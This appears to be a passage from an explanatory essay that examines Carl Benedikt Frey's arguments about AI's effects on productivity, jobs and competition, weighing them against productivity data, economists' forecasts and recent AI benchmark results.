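Employment totals also count every job equally, regardless of what it pays or who holds it. A translator who now earns less correcting a machine's drafts still counts as employed, as does a graduate who wanted to be a programmer but works in a shop. To find such losses, researchers would need to follow the same people for years and know when their employers adopted AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not link their records to firms' use of AI because ADP had removed the firms' identities.

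## Why does Frey expect AI to do little for productivity, and who disagrees?

Frey expects AI to raise productivity modestly and possibly only briefly. He thinks firms mostly use it to do existing work more cheaply, which has never been the main source of growth, and that people will have to spend much of the time it saves checking its output. Economists who expect more think AI will speed up a larger share of work. US output per hour has grown faster than Frey suggested, but there is little sign so far that AI is the reason.

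The question matters for jobs because Frey thinks new work comes mainly from new products. He told the World Economic Forum at Davos in 2026 that if people had done nothing but automate since 1800, they would have productive farms and cheap textiles but no aeroplanes, antibiotics or computers. In *AI Bust*, an interview with Info-Tech Research Group, he used the car to show how a new product creates work. Car makers needed component suppliers, the suppliers needed machine tools, and cars made road haulage and mass tourism possible. Computers created fewer new industries, mostly in a few places such as the San Francisco Bay Area. Frey thinks this is partly why the growth they brought faded within a decade, while the growth of 1920 to 1970 lasted much longer. Nearly every use of AI he could think of was automation or an improvement to an existing process.

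### Inventing and scaling up

Frey (2025), in *How Progress Ends*, surveys a thousand years of history to explain why technological progress so often stops. He argues that a technology needs different institutions at different stages. At first nobody knows which designs will work, so it helps to have many people trying different ones with money from different backers. Once a design is proven, the task is to produce it cheaply and in quantity, which a central bureaucracy can do well. Growth stalls when a country keeps the institutions of one stage after it has entered the next. A country that is behind can copy technology from abroad and go straight to scaling it up, so central direction often works until there is little left to copy.

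The Soviet Union is his most extreme case. Its planners could invest heavily in known technology, but an aircraft engineer with a new idea could ask only the Red Army and perhaps two or three other bodies for money. If they all refused, the idea went no further. In the United States, the venture capital firm Bessemer turned down Google in 1999, when AltaVista and Yahoo dominated internet search, but Google could go to other investors.

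Suppose, for illustration, that each funder has a one-in-ten chance of backing a strange but good idea. With four funders, the chance that at least one backs it is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34 per cent. With 40, it is almost 99 per cent. Real investors often copy one another, so the true advantage of having many funders is smaller.

Japan reached the same problem by a different route. After the Meiji Restoration of 1868, its government scouted for technologies abroad, set up pilot projects at home and sold them to emerging conglomerates, which expanded them. After the Second World War, the Allied occupation briefly tried to introduce American-style antitrust law, but the conglomerates re-formed as looser groups called keiretsu, whose members shared technology and traded steadily with each other. Japan caught up so quickly that by the 1980s many people expected it to overtake the United States.

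The same ties shut out newcomers, and Frey thinks this is a big part of why Japan missed the shift from hardware to software and the rise of e-commerce. He credits American regulators with keeping the US market open to newcomers. An antitrust case pushed IBM to separate its software from its hardware. Because the telephone monopoly AT&T had been broken up, no single company could decide what the internet was for when the government opened its research network to the public.

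Japan fits the theory well, but its property and share prices also collapsed in the early 1990s, and its working-age population soon began to shrink. Both would have slowed growth however its industry was structured. AT&T is also a mixed example, since its laboratories invented the transistor while it was a monopoly.

Frey accepts that central planning produced an early surge of growth in the Soviet Union. The reviewer for the Claremont Review of Books, an American conservative magazine, objects that the data are mostly party claims and that much of the output was of no use to people. If the reviewer is right, the Soviet Union is evidence that planning fails at the frontier, but not that it works for catching up. Japan's rise still gives some support to the catching-up half of the theory.

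FEPS's *No guide for the future* raises a more basic problem, which is how anyone could tell in advance that a country needs to change its institutions. The reviewer also found it unclear which stage Frey thinks we are in today. Critics of *The Technology Trap* had made a similar complaint about his distinction between labour-replacing and labour-enabling machines. Both the stages and the machines are much easier to classify once the outcome is known.

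### The United States, China and competition policy

Frey is clearer about individual countries. He thinks the United States and China are both becoming more centralised just when they need to explore. China had been decentralising for decades. According to the Claremont reviewer's summary, the government cut some 33 million jobs in state-owned enterprises after 1993, or 43 per cent of the total, and private employment in the cities rose from 11 million in 1992 to 79 million in 2007. The Communist Party has tightened its control again under Xi Jinping, who came to power in 2012. More than 70 per cent of private companies now have a party cell.

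In the United States, Frey blames large companies. Publishers Weekly's *How Progress Ends* (2025), a favourable review, describes his view that corporate oligarchs would rather stifle competition than invest in research. The internet and cloud computing have made it far cheaper to start a company, yet fewer new firms are entering. In the Info-Tech interview he gave several reasons:

- Corporate lobbying has roughly doubled since the 1990s, and it tends to go with regulation that protects existing firms.
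- Some large firms make "killer acquisitions", buying a promising start-up in order to shut it down.
- A patent lasts 20 years even if the technology is obsolete in 18 months, and digital patents overlap so much that small firms face high legal costs.

Small firms also find it harder to pay for compliance. Frey says Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, hurt young companies, while large technology firms made up for the cost by gaining market share.

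This affects jobs because large firms tend to use AI for automation, which cuts the costs of their existing business. New firms have no existing business to automate, so they are more likely to develop new products. Frey thinks an economy needs both automation and new products, as the Model T became a car for ordinary people only because Ford kept improving its production. But if few new firms enter, machines will destroy old jobs faster than new industries replace them.

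Frey doubts that breaking up Meta or Google would change much, since one social media platform would probably just replace another. He would rather help young firms stay independent. Apple, Microsoft, Google and Amazon went public and grew on their own, whereas YouTube, Instagram and WhatsApp sold to larger companies. He suggests that merger authorities look more at a start-up's value than at its turnover, which may be tiny, and that governments make it cheaper to run a listed company. He also wants a capable civil service to enforce competition. The United States began hiring officials on merit under the Pendleton Act before it took on monopolies with the Sherman Antitrust Act, and Frey thinks the recent cuts to its civil service go in the wrong direction.

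The AI industry is an awkward case for Frey's argument. OpenAI and Anthropic, founded in 2015 and 2021, compete with Google at the frontier, and neither has sold itself to an older company. But both have relied on large technology firms for money and computing power, and few other industries offer investors such large rewards.

The two critical reviews accuse Frey of opposite faults. The Claremont reviewer thinks he overrates the government's power to manage innovation without crushing it. FEPS thinks he treats legal and environmental safeguards as obstacles and leaves out labour rights, inequality and who bears the costs of progress. The criticism about safeguards goes too far, since he supports antitrust law and said at Davos that AI carries real risks that need regulation. The criticism about omissions is fairer. In interviews he recommends Denmark's "flexicurity", under which employers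 can dismiss people easily but the unemployed receive generous support for about two years. That would make losing a job less painful but give workers no say in how firms use AI.

### The verification tax

Frey applied these doubts to AI in his May 2026 essay for Social Europe, using the computer era as his benchmark. US output per hour grew by roughly 3 per cent a year in the late 1990s and early 2000s, the only such burst since growth slowed in the 1970s. He thinks we would be lucky if AI matched it.

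Computers and the internet mainly saved the time people had spent finding and sending information. A researcher no longer had to wait for a library book, and the text on the screen was the same as the one on the shelf. A spreadsheet could carry a wrong number forward, but it did the sums reliably. AI produces the finished text or code, and it can be wrong in ways that look plausible. Whoever is accountable for the result has to check it, which takes the same expertise that AI was supposed to replace. Frey calls this cost the *verification tax*:

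net time saved = time saved in producing the work − time spent checking it

Suppose a lawyer needs ten hours to write a brief and AI cuts the drafting to two. If checking takes three hours, the lawyer saves five. If the lawyer has to look up every case in the draft and checking takes nine hours, the brief takes an hour longer than it would without AI. Skipping the check is risky. In 2026 the New York law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed a court motion with invented citations, and the opposing lawyers noticed.

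Frey's evidence comes from two contrasting studies. In one, call-centre staff became 14 per cent more productive with AI, but they were answering standardised questions, where a bad answer is easy to spot. In the other, a randomised trial, experienced programmers working on their own open-source projects took about 19 per cent longer with AI, largely because they spent time prompting, waiting, reviewing and correcting. The trial is good evidence that checking can cancel out the gain, but the programmers used the tools of early 2025, before agents could finish a day's work, so it is weak evidence that checking still cancels out the gain for programmers.

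Checking can also become easier. Programmers can run automatic tests, and software can verify a formal proof line by line. Frey accepts that better checking would help, and calls for "verification infrastructure" such as audit trails and clear standards of diligence. One federal judge in Texas already requires lawyers to certify that they have verified any text drafted by AI. But Frey expects courts, insurers and professions to change much more slowly than the models do. His argument is strongest in fields like law and medicine, where no automatic test can establish that the advice was right.

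### What the productivity figures can show

Frey wrote that optimists cite the 1.8 per cent growth in output per hour in the last quarter of 2025, but that a cleaner measure from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco showed labour productivity growing by just 0.2 per cent over the year. Both figures understate recent growth.

The 1.8 per cent is an annualised rate for a single quarter. The same official release, reproduced in Used Car News' *Productivity Increased in Q4*, put growth at 2.5 per cent over the four quarters and 2.1 per cent for 2025 as a whole.

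The 0.2 per cent seems to refer to something else. The San Francisco Fed's adjusted series measures *total factor productivity*, which is how much an economy produces from all its inputs together, while labour productivity is output per hour worked. Leaving out some details, the two are related like this:

growth in output per hour = α × growth in capital per hour + growth in total factor productivity

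Here α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital. If α is one third and firms increase their equipment per hour of work by 6 per cent, output per hour grows by 2 per cent even if total factor productivity does not grow. The Overshoot, an economics newsletter, explains that the San Francisco Fed also strips out changes in labour quality and the business cycle. Frey therefore should not have compared the 0.2 per cent with the 3 per cent of the computer era, which is growth in output per hour.

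The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* gives some support to Frey's broader point. It found that labour productivity had risen since 2022 without a matching gain in total factor productivity, and concluded that workers had better tools but the economy had not made a more fundamental advance.

Growth in output per hour has nevertheless picked up.

| Period | Growth in US output per hour |
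|---|---|
| 1996–2004, yearly average | 3.3% |
| 2005–2022, yearly average | 1.5% |
| Recent years to mid-2026, yearly average | 2.5% |
| Third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |
| Third quarter of 2026, annualised | 4.9% |

The first three rows come from the San Francisco Fed's *FedViews* (2026) and cover the business sector. The last two exclude farms and come from Reuters' *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (2026). A decade of growth at 2.5 per cent a year would raise output per hour by 28 per cent, compared with 16 per cent at the earlier rate of 1.5 per cent.

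The 4.9 per cent is an annualised rate, so it looks more impressive than the actual rise in output per hour, which was 1.2 per cent in three months. Such figures also change a lot when they are revised. In November, Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reported a first estimate of 3.6 per cent for the same quarter.

None of these figures identifies the cause. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) reviewed the evidence for the Federal Reserve Board, mostly as it stood in June. They found that AI's effect on overall productivity appeared small so far and that the recent pickup probably had causes that predate the spread of generative AI. Most firms still used AI little or not at all.

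Building AI can also raise output before anyone gains from using it. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, reports that spending on computers and related equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4 per cent in the third quarter. A data centre counts towards national output when builders put it up, even if it later stands idle. (Imported chips do not, because statisticians subtract imports.)

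The most promising sign for optimists comes from the information sector. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that output per hour there has risen unusually quickly since generative AI arrived, much faster than in the economy as a whole. One would expect AI to affect this sector first, since it includes software firms. But technology companies also cut staff after hiring too many people during the pandemic, which would raise output per hour even without AI.

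Pethokoukis (2026), in *What the Federal Reserve Is Saying About the State of the AI Revolution*, accepts the Federal Reserve Board paper's finding but expects the gains to come. Fortune (2026) notes that firms invested heavily in computers for two decades before productivity responded, and quotes San Francisco Fed researchers on how hard it is to recognise a boom while it is happening. Frey himself also points out that electricity took around four decades to show up in the statistics. A slow start is therefore to be expected whether AI eventually brings a large boom, a small one or none.

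### How much do other economists expect?

One way to forecast AI's productivity gain is to multiply the share of work it will take on by the average cost saving. Daron Acemoglu used this method in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He estimated that within ten years AI would profitably perform tasks worth 4.6 per cent of the economy and make them 14.4 per cent cheaper, raising total factor productivity by 0.66 per cent over the decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel applied their own reading of the evidence to Acemoglu's framework in *AI and Growth* (2024) and got a median of 0.68 percentage points a year, about ten times as much.

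The formula shows that they disagree about how many tasks AI will take over and how much it will save on each. If Frey is right about verification, the savings will be smaller than experiments on drafting suggest. But the formula covers only work that people already do, so it leaves out the new products and industries that Frey thinks matter most.

Christopher Pissarides, who shared the 2010 Nobel prize in economics, holds a view similar to Frey's. The Next Web's *AI won't restore an era of rapid growth* reports his view that up to 40 per cent of jobs in Britain and the United States, in fields such as nursing and hospitality, will gain little from AI. If those jobs produced 40 per cent of output and gained nothing, the rest of the economy would have to improve by an extra 2.5 per cent a year to add 1.5 points to overall growth. Pissarides thinks the gains optimists need are implausibly large.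 Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, is more hopeful and has said AI "may well ride to the rescue", though it will take time.

Anthropic has published much higher numbers, as scenarios rather than forecasts. *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026) lists them as annual economic growth of 2.4, 5.4 or 15.4 per cent. At those rates, an economy would double in about 29, 13 and 5 years respectively. Broadband, by comparison, added about one percentage point to US growth in the late 1990s. The fastest scenario includes 12 per cent unemployment, and 18 per cent among people who do cognitive work. The article objects that most such studies examine how much more AI will let people produce, not what the extra output will be for. Frey's emphasis on new products is a version of the same objection.

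### Is scaling running out?

Frey also thinks that improving AI will require new ideas. At Davos he said that the era of improving it by adding data and computing power was coming to an end, and that AI still struggles when circumstances change. A system that manages a shop's stock may work well until a pandemic changes what people buy. He compares today's AI to the early steam engines, which burned so much fuel that they were used for little except pumping water out of coal mines until James Watt's separate condenser made them efficient.

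Frey's book relies on a test called ARC, which the software engineer François Chollet designed in 2019 to measure how well a machine learns unfamiliar tasks. According to the Claremont review, language models grew ten-thousandfold between 2019 and 2024 while their scores stayed close to zero, and an OpenAI model scored about 5 per cent. This evidence was out of date before the book appeared, because in December 2024 OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, scored about 76 per cent. That result partly supports Frey, because o3 relied on a new idea and not just greater size, but the idea came much sooner than his pessimism suggested.

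The results of 2026 are stronger evidence against Frey's view. In October, for example, OpenAI published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a mathematical problem about waves that had been open since 1991. The models could not have found the proof by repeating what people had already written. AI progress has not slowed, even if older methods are scaling more slowly.

His point about unfamiliar situations has held up better. In *Humanity's First Exam*, which Google researchers published in November 2026, the five best models correctly answered 96 to 98 per cent of questions that people find easy. When they had to be right every time, across repeated attempts and close variants of a question, the average fell to 86 per cent. The lower figure matters more to a firm deciding whether to check AI's work. AI has also had trouble inventing methods. Epoch AI reported in October that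 two models, asked to improve how AI systems are trained, achieved 15 and 2 per cent of the gain from a method people had recently devised.

Frey could be right about productivity even if he is wrong about scaling. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that AI's capabilities will keep improving quickly but that people and organisations will set the pace of its effects. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's abilities on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks, which fits the verification tax. Their position is easier to defend than Frey's because it does not depend on AI progress stalling.

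Much of Frey's own argument takes the same form. He describes two obstacles that better models would not remove. Even if AI speeds up drug discovery, companies still have to pay for clinical trials, which few can afford. Universities reward academics for publishing often, so Frey expects academics to use AI to take on more projects, although people who spread their attention across many projects are less likely to make a breakthrough.

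### Can AI displace workers without raising productivity?

Frey warns that many skilled workers will lose their status or their jobs because of AI, but that AI will do little for productivity. These claims seem to conflict, because labour productivity is output divided by hours. If firms produce the same output with 10 per cent fewer hours, output per hour rises by 11 per cent. Rapid job losses across the economy would therefore produce a productivity boom, unless output fell as well.

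Acemoglu and Restrepo's idea of "so-so" technologies, which replace workers but save little money, partly explains how AI could displace many workers yet do little for productivity. Suppose a firm pays 100 clerks $50,000 each, or $5 million a year, and then replaces 40 of them with software that costs $1.9 million. It saves $2 million in wages, so its total costs fall by only $100,000, or 2 per cent. Total factor productivity rises by about the same percentage, and the firm has little room to cut prices and win new customers.

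Output per remaining clerk, however, has risen by 67 per cent. If the 40 stay unemployed, output per hour across the country rises too, because hours fall while output stays the same. National output per hour stays low only if they find new jobs in which they produce much less than before. So-so technology can therefore explain why many people lose out while the economy gains little, but it cannot explain mass unemployment alongside stagnant output per hour. Frey expects most displaced professionals to keep working for less money or standing rather than become unemployed, which is compatible with weak growth on either measure.

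Labour productivity in the United States has recently risen faster than total factor productivity. So-so technology would produce this pattern, as could any investment boom. The boom in data centres is the more likely explanation because so few firms use AI intensively.

Frey expects the first wave of disruption from AI to be offshoring, with some people losing their jobs to workers abroad rather than to machines. He told Info-Tech that an accountant in Toronto earns roughly ten times as much as one in Manila. If AI narrows the gap in what the two can do, and machine translation removes the language barrier, employers will move the work. He thinks this could help poorer countries grow by exporting services. His evidence is still anecdotal and consists of a few companies that have moved jobs to India.
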